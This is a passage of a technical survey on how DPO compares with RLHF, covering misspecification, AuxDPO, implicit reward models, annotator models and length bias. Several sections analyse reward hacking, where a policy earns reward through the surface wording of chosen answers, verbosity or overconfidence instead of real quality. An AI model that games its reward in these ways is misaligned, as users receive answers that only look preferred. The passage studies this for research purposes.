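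The first answer's implicit reward exceeds the third's by $\beta\theta$, and the true difference is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between these two answers, DPO fits $\beta\theta = 1$, so $\theta = 0.1$ when $\beta = 10$. The probabilities of the three answers become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The second answer, which is the best, has lost probability, and the expected reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.97.

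The next table repeats the calculation for other datasets, all with unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| First and third | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.01 |
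| First and second | −0.05 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |
| Second and third | −0.2 | 0.269 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 2.07 |

RLHF with the true rewards gives $\theta = -0.05$, which matches the fourth row. It can't lower the expected reward in any policy class, because staying at the reference policy is always an option and has no KL penalty. The last row has a higher expected reward, but its KL penalty of 0.13 is more than the 0.07 it gains in reward.

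Song and colleagues' global coverage condition holds here with $C = 3$, since the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. But their guarantee also requires DPO to learn the reward accurately on the reference policy's answers, which it can't do with this policy.

The loss of reward is small because $\beta = 10$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, where Gopalan and colleagues' approximations are accurate. At $\beta = 1$, the same comparisons of the first and third answers reduce the best answer's probability to 9% and the expected reward to 1.85. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the first answer almost every time, for a reward of 2, while RLHF with the true rewards would reach nearly 3.

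The example counts as reward hacking if the starting policy is the baseline. As $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.1, the policy's average implicit reward rises and its average true reward falls. The true reward falls from the first step, though, without the initial improvement seen in overoptimization.

If the other two pairs are equally common, the policy moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of the first and third answers make up more than about 65% of the data. If both candidates came from the uniform reference policy, each pair would make up only a third. More generally, the formulas imply that DPO and RLHF agree to a first approximation when both candidates come from the reference policy, reward gaps are small and $\beta$ is large. In that case, DPO's projection weights each answer by how often the reference policy produces it, as RLHF does. Misspecification is therefore more dangerous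 when the answers come from other models, as in UltraFeedback.

The optimal policy can still prefer the rejected answer when the reference policy strongly favours it, so a trained policy with that preference isn't necessarily misspecified. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases. But they acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also prefers the rejected answer, and the derivation of DPO from RLHF never requires the optimal policy to rank the chosen answer first. Their result is better read as a warning that neither method guarantees the right ranking when the reference policy is strongly biased against it.

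### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that many reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. In the example, a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between the first two answers and leaves the third nearly unchanged. When $\beta$ is large, the policy RLHF finds therefore depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, and adding the same number to both does not change it.

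AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable $\delta$ to each answer's implicit reward, and permits only values of $\delta$ that would leave RLHF's solution unchanged. In the example, this means adding a number $c$ to the first two answers. The model can now match all the true reward gaps:

$$\beta\theta + c = 1, \qquad -\beta\theta + c = 2$$

The first equation describes the gap between the first and third answers, and the second describes the gap between the second and third. Solving them gives $c = 1.5$ and $\beta\theta = -0.5$, so $\theta = -0.05$ at $\beta = 10$, as under RLHF. The proportions of the three pairs no longer affect the solution. The data must still connect all three answers, because comparing only the first and third leaves one equation with two unknowns.

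For a language model, AuxDPO learns two auxiliary variables for each training pair, one per answer, and discards them after training. The general constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

where the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters. In practice, the method estimates this average from the training answers and adds a penalty on its squared length.

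Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and RewardBench 2 (pairs of chosen and rejected answers). They trained each model on either 80% of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, then measured how often it scored the correct or chosen answer higher than a wrong or rejected one. Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO.

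| Model | MMLU-Pro, trained on benchmark | MMLU-Pro, trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, trained on benchmark | RewardBench 2, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, AuxDPO beat DPO in every cell, and IPO beat AuxDPO in only one. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback and then generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 39.3%, while DPO raised it to 27.1%. On history questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%.

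These gains are large, but it isn't clear that they come from correcting misspecification. The theory predicts that AuxDPO helps most when the policy is least flexible, and Gopalan and colleagues did find a marked advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. But the results in the table come from training all the parameters. A fully trained model has far more parameters than the dataset has answers, so the gradients in the constraint are probably linearly independent, in which case only $\delta = 0$ satisfies it exactly. AuxDPO avoids this solution by enforcing the constraint loosely, one batch at a time, and keeping $\delta$ away from zero. A simpler possible explanation for the gains is that the auxiliary variables can absorb part of a pair's loss, which reduces the pressure on the policy to fit each label.

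### A limited reward model

The comparison with RLHF assumes that its reward model has learned the true rewards. If the reward model instead has the same limitation as the policy, it can give the three answers only rewards of the form $(w, -w, 0)$. Training it on comparisons of the first and third answers then gives $w = 1$. The best policy for that reward at $\beta = 10$ has $\theta = 0.1$, the same as under DPO. An explicit reward model therefore avoids this failure only if it can express rewards that the policy can't.

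Nika, Mandal and colleagues study the opposite case in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), where the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't. Their reward models are linear in one set of features, and the logarithms of their policies' probabilities are linear in another, apart from the normalizing constant. If the best linear reward model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on any answer, their bound on how far RLHF falls short of the best policy includes a term of $2\epsilon$, which more data can't reduce. The corresponding term for DPO is the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a quantity proportional to $\beta$. A developer can shrink that quantity by lowering $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of labels $n$ grows.

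This doesn't contradict Gopalan and colleagues, whose example violates the assumption that the policy is flexible. It also doesn't prove that RLHF does worse with a limited reward model, because an upper bound can overstate the error. Together, the two papers suggest that the better method is the one whose learned component, the reward model or the policy, can more closely represent what it has to learn. Developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same language model, so theory alone can't determine which one can do this better.

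### Implicit and explicit rewards from the same language model

Researchers can compare implicit and explicit rewards directly by training both kinds of reward model from the same language model on the same labels. The explicit model computes its score from the network's hidden vector after processing the whole answer. Several studies have found that implicit rewards rank new answers less accurately than explicit ones. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute this to implicit rewards relying more on the particular tokens in an answer.

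Their analysis holds the hidden vectors fixed and asks how training on one pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

$$h_{\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big)$$

where $h$ is an answer's hidden vector. The wording of $\bar y$ matters only through $h_{\bar y}$. Hidden vectors tend to encode meaning, so an answer that means the same as the chosen one should gain reward even if it has no words in common with it.

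For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in $\bar y$ and a token in one of the training answers. Suppose token $t$ follows the text $c$ in $\bar y$, and token $t'$ follows the text $c'$ in the chosen answer. Their contribution is the inner product of the hidden vectors for $c$ and $c'$, multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[t=t'] - \pi(t\mid c') - \pi(t'\mid c) + \sum_v \pi(v\mid c)\,\pi(v\mid c')$$

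The rejected answer's tokens contribute in the same way with the opposite sign. The coefficient $\rho$ is positive when the two tokens are the same and can be negative when they differ. Suppose in both places the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50% and "Sure" 40%, with the rest spread over many other tokens. If the chosen answer has "Yes", then $\rho$ is about 0.41 for another answer with "Yes" and −0.49 for one with "Sure". Training on "Yes" therefore tends to lower the reward of "Sure", because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other.

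In a simplified case, the implicit reward learns nothing about tokens that are absent from the training answers. Suppose every training answer is a single token and the hidden vectors stay fixed. The difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities then depends only on those two tokens' output vectors, so training changes only the output vectors of tokens in the training answers. Two tokens that never appear there keep the same difference in log-probability as under the reference policy, so their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such pairs stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones in the same way for old and new tokens.

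They then trained all the parameters of four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Accuracy this far below 50% means training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases, as expected when $\rho$ is negative.

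More realistic tests gave less extreme results. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. They then measured accuracy on similar data, on answers that had a similar meaning or subject but a different form, and on other subjects.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
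| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The strongest support for the token explanation is the fifth row, where the implicit models did little better than chance on mathematics from a different source. The UltraFeedback results support it less clearly. The explicit models lost 8.7 points under paraphrasing and translation while the implicit models lost only 4.4, so the gap between them narrowed. Razin and colleagues argue that the test set already differs from the training set mainly in wording, which would explain why the implicit models started so far behind. Their explanation doesn't cover the third row, where the implicit models were about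 10 points better, and they leave that result to future work.

They also tested three rival explanations. The most popular is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because the same network must both generate good answers and recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can recognize correct answers without being able to generate them. To score every correct answer at least 1 above every incorrect one at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy needs to raise the probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over the reference policy. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in $10^{30}$ attempts, the trained policy will still practically never produce one.

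In one experiment, Pythia-1B was trained as both an implicit and an explicit reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit models identified them with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but generated no correct routes.

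The other two explanations for the gap in accuracy are that an implicit reward depends on the hidden vectors at every token and that it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the hidden vectors at every token, and when they trained implicit models without a reference policy.

In the agreement experiment, implicit and explicit reward models both fitted the training labels perfectly, so reliance on tokens isn't strictly misspecification. The models differ in which of many perfect fits training reaches. Reliance on tokens still matters for reward hacking, because a policy can earn implicit reward by using the words of the chosen answers without what made those answers good. Explicit reward models have this problem to a lesser degree, since they also lost accuracy on reworded answers. Both kinds can learn other surface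 cues, such as length.

### Wrong models of the annotator

The model of how people choose can also be wrong. Bradley–Terry assumes a single reward function behind all the labels, but different people usually label different pairs. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* gives the example of two annotators who judge coffee at various temperatures. One likes it iced and the other hot, and the dataset doesn't record who gave each label. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

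For a smaller example of how this happens, suppose two annotators compare iced, lukewarm and hot coffee, choosing each drink in a pair with probability proportional to its weight. The first annotator gives the drinks weights of 100, 30 and 1, and the second gives them 1, 30 and 100. Each labels half of the comparisons. The first chooses lukewarm over iced 23% of the time and the second 97%, so lukewarm wins 60% of these comparisons overall. It also beats hot coffee 60% of the time for the same reason, and iced and hot coffee tie.

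A single reward function can fit all three rates exactly, so we cannot tell from the labels that there were two annotators. With equal reference probabilities, the DPO policy serves lukewarm coffee 43% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF with an explicit reward model would learn the same rewards and have the same optimal policy. Lukewarm coffee has the highest average reward here, so it is a reasonable choice for a café that can serve only one drink, but a poor one for a café that can ask each customer.

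The same paper repeats the test with language models. It trains one model on short sentences, one on long sentences and one on both, and uses the first two as simulated annotators. For each of about 33,000 pairs of sentences from the third model, one annotator, picked at random, chose between them. After training on these labels, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have. When the labels came instead from one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model wrote both. The technique that separated the two annotators' preferences in the coffee example, without knowing who had given each label, failed on the language models.

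Some patterns of preference don't fit any reward function. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce such a cycle. The three preference rates are equal, so the three reward gaps would have to be equal too. But the gaps must also add up to zero, since they lead from A back to A, so each gap would be zero and the model would predict 50% for every pair.

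With equal numbers of each comparison, the fit is a three-way tie. Otherwise the result depends on the counts. If the dataset contains no comparisons of C with A, the model fits the other two pairs exactly and gives A odds of 4 to 1 over C, although people prefer C by 2 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal reference probabilities, the DPO policy makes A about a million times as likely as C. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss has the same problem.

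Higuchi and Suzuki's DDRO avoids this limit because it trains the model toward the distribution of approved answers instead of a reward. They trained four models on UltraFeedback's pairs, and for each one DDRO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's. Cyclic preferences can't explain that advantage, because UltraFeedback's labels come from numerical ratings, as Viano and colleagues note, and numerical ratings of a prompt's answers can't produce a cycle.

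## Does the theory predict longer answers?

Models trained with DPO often write longer answers than the models they started from, and the extra text doesn't always make the answers better. There are three main explanations. Annotators may prefer longer answers, in which case the implicit reward accurately reflects their preference. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it may grow with length whatever the annotators prefer. Or the policy may learn a mild trend from the lengths in the data and extend it to answers much longer than any the annotators judged.

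| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Annotators prefer length | The lengthening follows the labels, and other features that annotators like become more common too |
| Log ratios add up over tokens | Answers lengthen even if the labels are neutral about length, and stop lengthening if both answers in a pair count equally many tokens |
| The policy extrapolates | The implicit reward depends on length more strongly outside the range of the data than inside it |

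Only extrapolation is the kind of estimation error that poor coverage causes. If annotators prefer longer answers, the answers will get longer even if the estimated ratio is exactly right.

### How much lengthening the labels imply

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) published the first study of length in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and, separately, on Reddit summaries. In both datasets the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as either. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. In one dialogue run, the answers had almost doubled in length after a tenth of an epoch. The answers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, grew much less when it was trained on UltraFeedback, from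 252 to 276 tokens.

A doubling looks far out of proportion to the labels, but DPO's own formulas predict something close to it. (This is an inference from the formulas, not a published result.) Suppose both candidates come from the reference policy and reward differences are small. Under Bradley–Terry, the chosen answers are then longer than the rejected ones by about the covariance of length and reward. The optimal policy's answers are longer than the reference policy's by about the same covariance divided by $\beta$. Writing $L$ for length,

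$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[L] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{chosen}}]-\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{rejected}}]}{\beta}$$

| Dataset | Mean chosen length | Mean rejected length | Predicted increase, β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Summaries | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 5 | 27 | 54 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted increase is about 50% for dialogues and 74% for summaries. A policy can therefore produce answers far longer than those in the training data without having extrapolated wrongly. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because changing the length adds little KL divergence. If answer lengths follow an exponential distribution, doubling the average adds only 0.31 nats, a penalty of 0.03 in reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

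The agreement could still be a coincidence, because trained policies are not at their theoretical optimum. Park and colleagues' own remedy shows this. They subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result, known as R-DPO, adds a term to the difference of implicit rewards inside the loss:

$$\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

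Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer gets $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ toward the required gap from its length alone, so the policy learns less from that pair.

The dialogue experiments used $\alpha = 0.01$. If the starting model's answer lengths are roughly exponentially distributed with a mean of 78 tokens, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would write answers of about 9 tokens. The regularized models' answers were slightly longer than the starting model's. The formula can therefore predict the direction of the change and how it varies with $\beta$, but the exact sizes it predicts are unreliable.

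### Features that don't change the token count

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) has the best evidence for separating annotator preference from the other explanations. In one experiment, every answer ended with a signature, and simulated annotators favoured certain names by about 1 in log-odds. The starting model signed with favoured and other names about equally often. After DPO, it used the favoured ones 96 to 99% of the time. Token sums and extrapolation can't explain how DPO amplified this moderate preference, because changing a name barely changes the token count and the data contained many examples of both kinds of name.

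The second experiment used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. These annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting almost equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. If DPO simply passed on their preferences, we would expect both length and formatting to increase. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, average length rose by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share of formatted answers rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs.

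This difference counts against annotator preference as a complete explanation, though less than it first appears. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the formatting rate for length, which removes any formatting that came with longer answers. The implicit reward had also learned to favour both Markdown and longer answers, although only the preference for length clearly changed what the model wrote. On new pairs, the reward predicted the labels 6.6 percentage points better when the answers differed in formatting than when they did not, and the corresponding figure for length was 12.6 points.

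BA-DPO tries to keep the annotators' bias out of the policy. It adds a separate term to the loss for how much annotators favour a declared feature:

$$\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\theta(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and training fits $\theta$ together with the policy. In the signature experiment, this removed 81 to 95% of the shift. On MultiPref, it removed about half of the lengthening for both the small Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B.

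The other half may have the same cause. The method counts an answer as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, so it ignores a preference for an answer that is 20% longer. It is also impossible to tell from the labels whether annotators are biased toward length or the longer answers are better, because adding the same amount to the reward of every long answer and subtracting it from every annotator's $\theta$ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. BA-DPO attributes the preference to bias because training starts from a policy without that preference.

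### Does adding up tokens favour long answers?

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.02 nats. The answer's log ratio is 4 nats at 200 tokens and 8 nats at 400. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, so the model predicts that people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, even though its tokens are no better than the shorter answer's.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO inherently favour longer answers. In their account, DPO overestimates the reward gap when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. But whether it does depends on the signs of the log ratios. The table gives the log-ratio gap, in nats, for a pair with one 400-token and one 200-token answer.

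| Log ratio per token | 400-token answer chosen | 200-token answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 in both answers | +4 | −4 |
| −0.02 in both answers | −4 | +4 |
| +0.02 in the chosen, −0.02 in the rejected | +12 | +12 |

Lu and colleagues' account fits the first row. The second row is at least as realistic, because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, and in that case the sum favours the shorter one. In the third row, length makes no difference.

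The loss also corrects the trend in the first row. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.40 when the long answer is chosen and 0.60 when the short one is. If the labels don't depend on length, pairs with short chosen answers produce larger updates until the trend disappears. At the optimum, two equally good answers have the same log ratio regardless of length, so the longer one has a smaller average per token.

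*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument, based on gradients. It shows that the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to each answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. A longer answer usually has a much lower probability, so its derivative is much larger. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the derivative for the 400-token answer is about $10^{60}$ times the derivative for the 200-token answer.

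This factor cancels in the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A parameter change that moves both log-probabilities by the same amount moves the longer answer's probability $10^{60}$ times less, which exactly offsets the larger derivative. A longer answer still contributes more tokens to the gradient, which can strengthen whatever preference the pair trains, including a preference for short answers when the short one was chosen. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen answers are systematically longer. The bias therefore comes from the labels, and the token count affects how fast the model learns it.

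Lu and colleagues' main experiment supports this more limited role. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu-2-13B on each subset, with DPO and with their method, SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each answer.

| Training data | Average over five benchmarks, DPO | Average over five benchmarks, SamPO |
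|---|---|---|
| Chosen always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen answer was always shorter, DPO's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, collapsed to 6.0, compared with 33.9 for SamPO. One would expect this collapse from DPO because the data are separable: a model can classify every pair by length alone. SamPO used the same labels and mostly avoided the collapse, so counting every token does make DPO learn a length rule more strongly, but the rule that lowered DPO's score here was a preference for short answers.

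### Extrapolation to longer answers

Park and colleagues favour extrapolation as the explanation for verbosity. They found that the relationship between length and implicit reward was weak or absent on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers written by the trained policy. They conclude that the implicit reward acquires a strong length bias outside its training distribution, much as explicit reward models do when a policy produces unfamiliar answers.

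Summing log ratios over tokens could produce much the same pattern without any extrapolation. For answers that a policy writes itself, the average log ratio per token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If it is about 0.02 nats at every position, the total log ratio averages 4 nats at 200 tokens and 8 nats at 400, even if the policy learned nothing about length in training. For answers from the reference policy, the average per token is negative, so the total tends to fall with length. The dataset's answers lie between these two cases, which could explain why their log ratios show little relationship with length.

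A wider range of lengths also makes the same trend easier to see. If length explains 10% of the variation in reward, doubling the spread of lengths raises that share to 31%, assuming the slope and the remaining variation stay the same.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the linear regression of log ratio on length for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using each policy's own answers at many checkpoints and values of $\beta$. Length explained much more of the variation in log ratio for the 1B model than for the larger ones. It also explained more for policies that stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence.

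The result for small models doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the 1B model also moved further from its reference at the same $\beta$, and a larger divergence per token makes the token-sum effect stronger. The result for tight budgets is more informative. If tokens are independent, changes are small, and answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, summing alone would let length explain about 20% of the variation at a divergence of 0.02 nats per token and 56% at 0.1. Length should therefore explain more of the variation as the policy moves away from the reference, but Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite.

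Their hypothesis is that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to move, relies on simple features first. This agrees with Park and colleagues' training run, in which length rose sharply at the start, and with Liu and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-13B needed a stronger length correction than the more capable Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. But learning length first doesn't show that a policy extrapolates it wrongly, because the policy could learn a real preference for length early and subtler preferences later. To show wrong extrapolation, one would have to ask people to judge answers of the new lengths and compare their choices with the implicit reward.

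### What the corrections reveal

If adding up tokens is the main cause of verbosity, removing the difference in token counts should mostly cure it. Several methods do this in different ways:

- **LD-DPO**, by Liu and colleagues, finds the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probability of every later token in the longer answer by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary DPO.
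- **SamPO** draws a random sample of tokens from the longer answer, as many as the shorter answer has, and sums only their log ratios.
- **Per-token averaging** divides an answer's total by its length. SimPO averages log-probabilities, and other methods average log ratios.
- **POET** cuts the longer answer off at the length of the shorter one. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, introduced it.

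In the example with 0.02 nats per token, DPO gives the 400-token answer a log ratio of 8 nats and the 200-token answer 4. LD-DPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ changes these to 6 and 4, SamPO and POET make both 4, and averaging over tokens makes both 0.02.

The next table gives average answer lengths. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama-3-8B base model, Lu and colleagues trained Tulu-2-13B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, and Ferrara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Mistral lengths are probably in characters and the others are in tokens, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

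| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 | – |
| Tulu-2-13B | 262 | 372 | 250 | 336 | 339 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 | 375 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 931 | 1,569 | – | 1,777 | 1,319 | – | 1,401 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 289 | 385 | 311 | – | 421 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 378 | 317 | – | 383 | – | – |

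SamPO is the cleanest test of token sums, because it keeps the labels, the reference policy and tokens from every part of the answer. It removed about half of the lengthening for the Llama-3-8B base model, 39% for Mistral and 30% for Tulu. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, by 36 tokens for Qwen and by a negligible amount for Llama-3.1. Lu and colleagues found that, compared with DPO, SamPO lengthened Reddit summaries from 54 tokens to 70 and shortened dialogue answers from 250 to 113. Token sums therefore affect length, but they can make answers either longer or shorter.

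POET equalizes the token counts exactly, but about three quarters of the lengthening remained for Mistral. It did improve the answers, raising Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 24.7%, from 12.9% with DPO. SamPO reached 22.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute POET's gain to the early tokens, where most of the difference in quality appears, but SamPO came close while drawing tokens from the whole answer. Cutting each answer to half its length reached only 17.2%, so equalizing the token counts matters more than shortening the answers.

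POET also depends on the better answer still being better after the cut. This held for 91 to 99% of pairs in three datasets, as judged by a reward model, but Xiao and colleagues warn that it may not hold in mathematics, where the final answer comes last. When they combined POET with SimPO, the length of Mistral's answers rose from 1,777 to 1,939. This increase shouldn't happen if differences in token count are the main cause of verbosity.

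On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's in all six of Liu and colleagues' settings. This doesn't identify the cause, because LD-DPO also discards some of the information about length in the labels. An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives better evidence. DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens, compared with 352 when the correction was applied only to chosen answers and 351 when it was applied only to rejected ones. If DPO's answers grew longer only because training raised the probability of the extra tokens in long chosen answers, weakening the signal from long rejected answers should have made the outputs longer, but they got shorter. The best $\alpha$ was never zero, so the extra tokens also contain information about quality.

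R-DPO shortened answers everywhere, but this doesn't support any one of the three explanations over the others, because a large enough penalty on length will shorten answers whatever made them long. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests, R-DPO overcorrected, and the implicit reward ended up favoring shorter answers more than the annotators did.

### Why averaging is not a neutral correction

Averaging is now common. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses DPO with the mean log ratio because a summed gap partly reflects length. It sets $\beta$ to 5, equivalent to 0.025 on the sum for a 200-token answer and 0.0125 for a 400-token answer.

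Averaging the log-ratio over tokens removes length from the reward, but the policy's behaviour still depends on the whole answer's ratio, which is the exponential of the sum. If a 200-token and a 400-token answer each average 0.02 nats per token, an averaged loss gives them the same reward. Yet the policy makes the shorter answer about 55 times as likely as under the reference model, and the longer one nearly 3,000 times as likely. The policy can therefore favour long answers when the averages are positive and short ones when they are negative. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ also no longer cancels between answers of different lengths, so the derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective doesn't apply.

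The experimental results are mixed, as this suggests. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an averaged version of DPO, rescaled by the mean length of the two answers, removed 81% of Tulu's lengthening. Xiao and colleagues found that SimPO gave longer answers than DPO for Mistral, but Lu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers shrank to 15 tokens on the dialogue data, with replies such as "Sure!". SimPO also drops the reference policy and adds a margin, so its results can't isolate the effect of averaging.

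*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested length normalization in a method that weights tokens by attention. Normalization significantly lowered scores on the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The paper notes that normalization also reduces the effective $\beta$, so the lower scores may come from weaker regularization.

### Explicit reward models and bias substitution

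Verbosity also occurs without an implicit reward. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes earlier work reporting that explicit reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing useful. These models score the whole answer rather than adding up log ratios over tokens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats verbosity, like sycophancy and excessive formatting, as a general result of compressing many human values into a single score.

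Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often with and without the padding. An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly about half the time without padding and much more often with it. Several newer models did worse with padding, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. The direction of the bias seems to follow the data, as the annotator explanation predicts.

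Removing a length bias may also introduce a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, with and without a penalty on length. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

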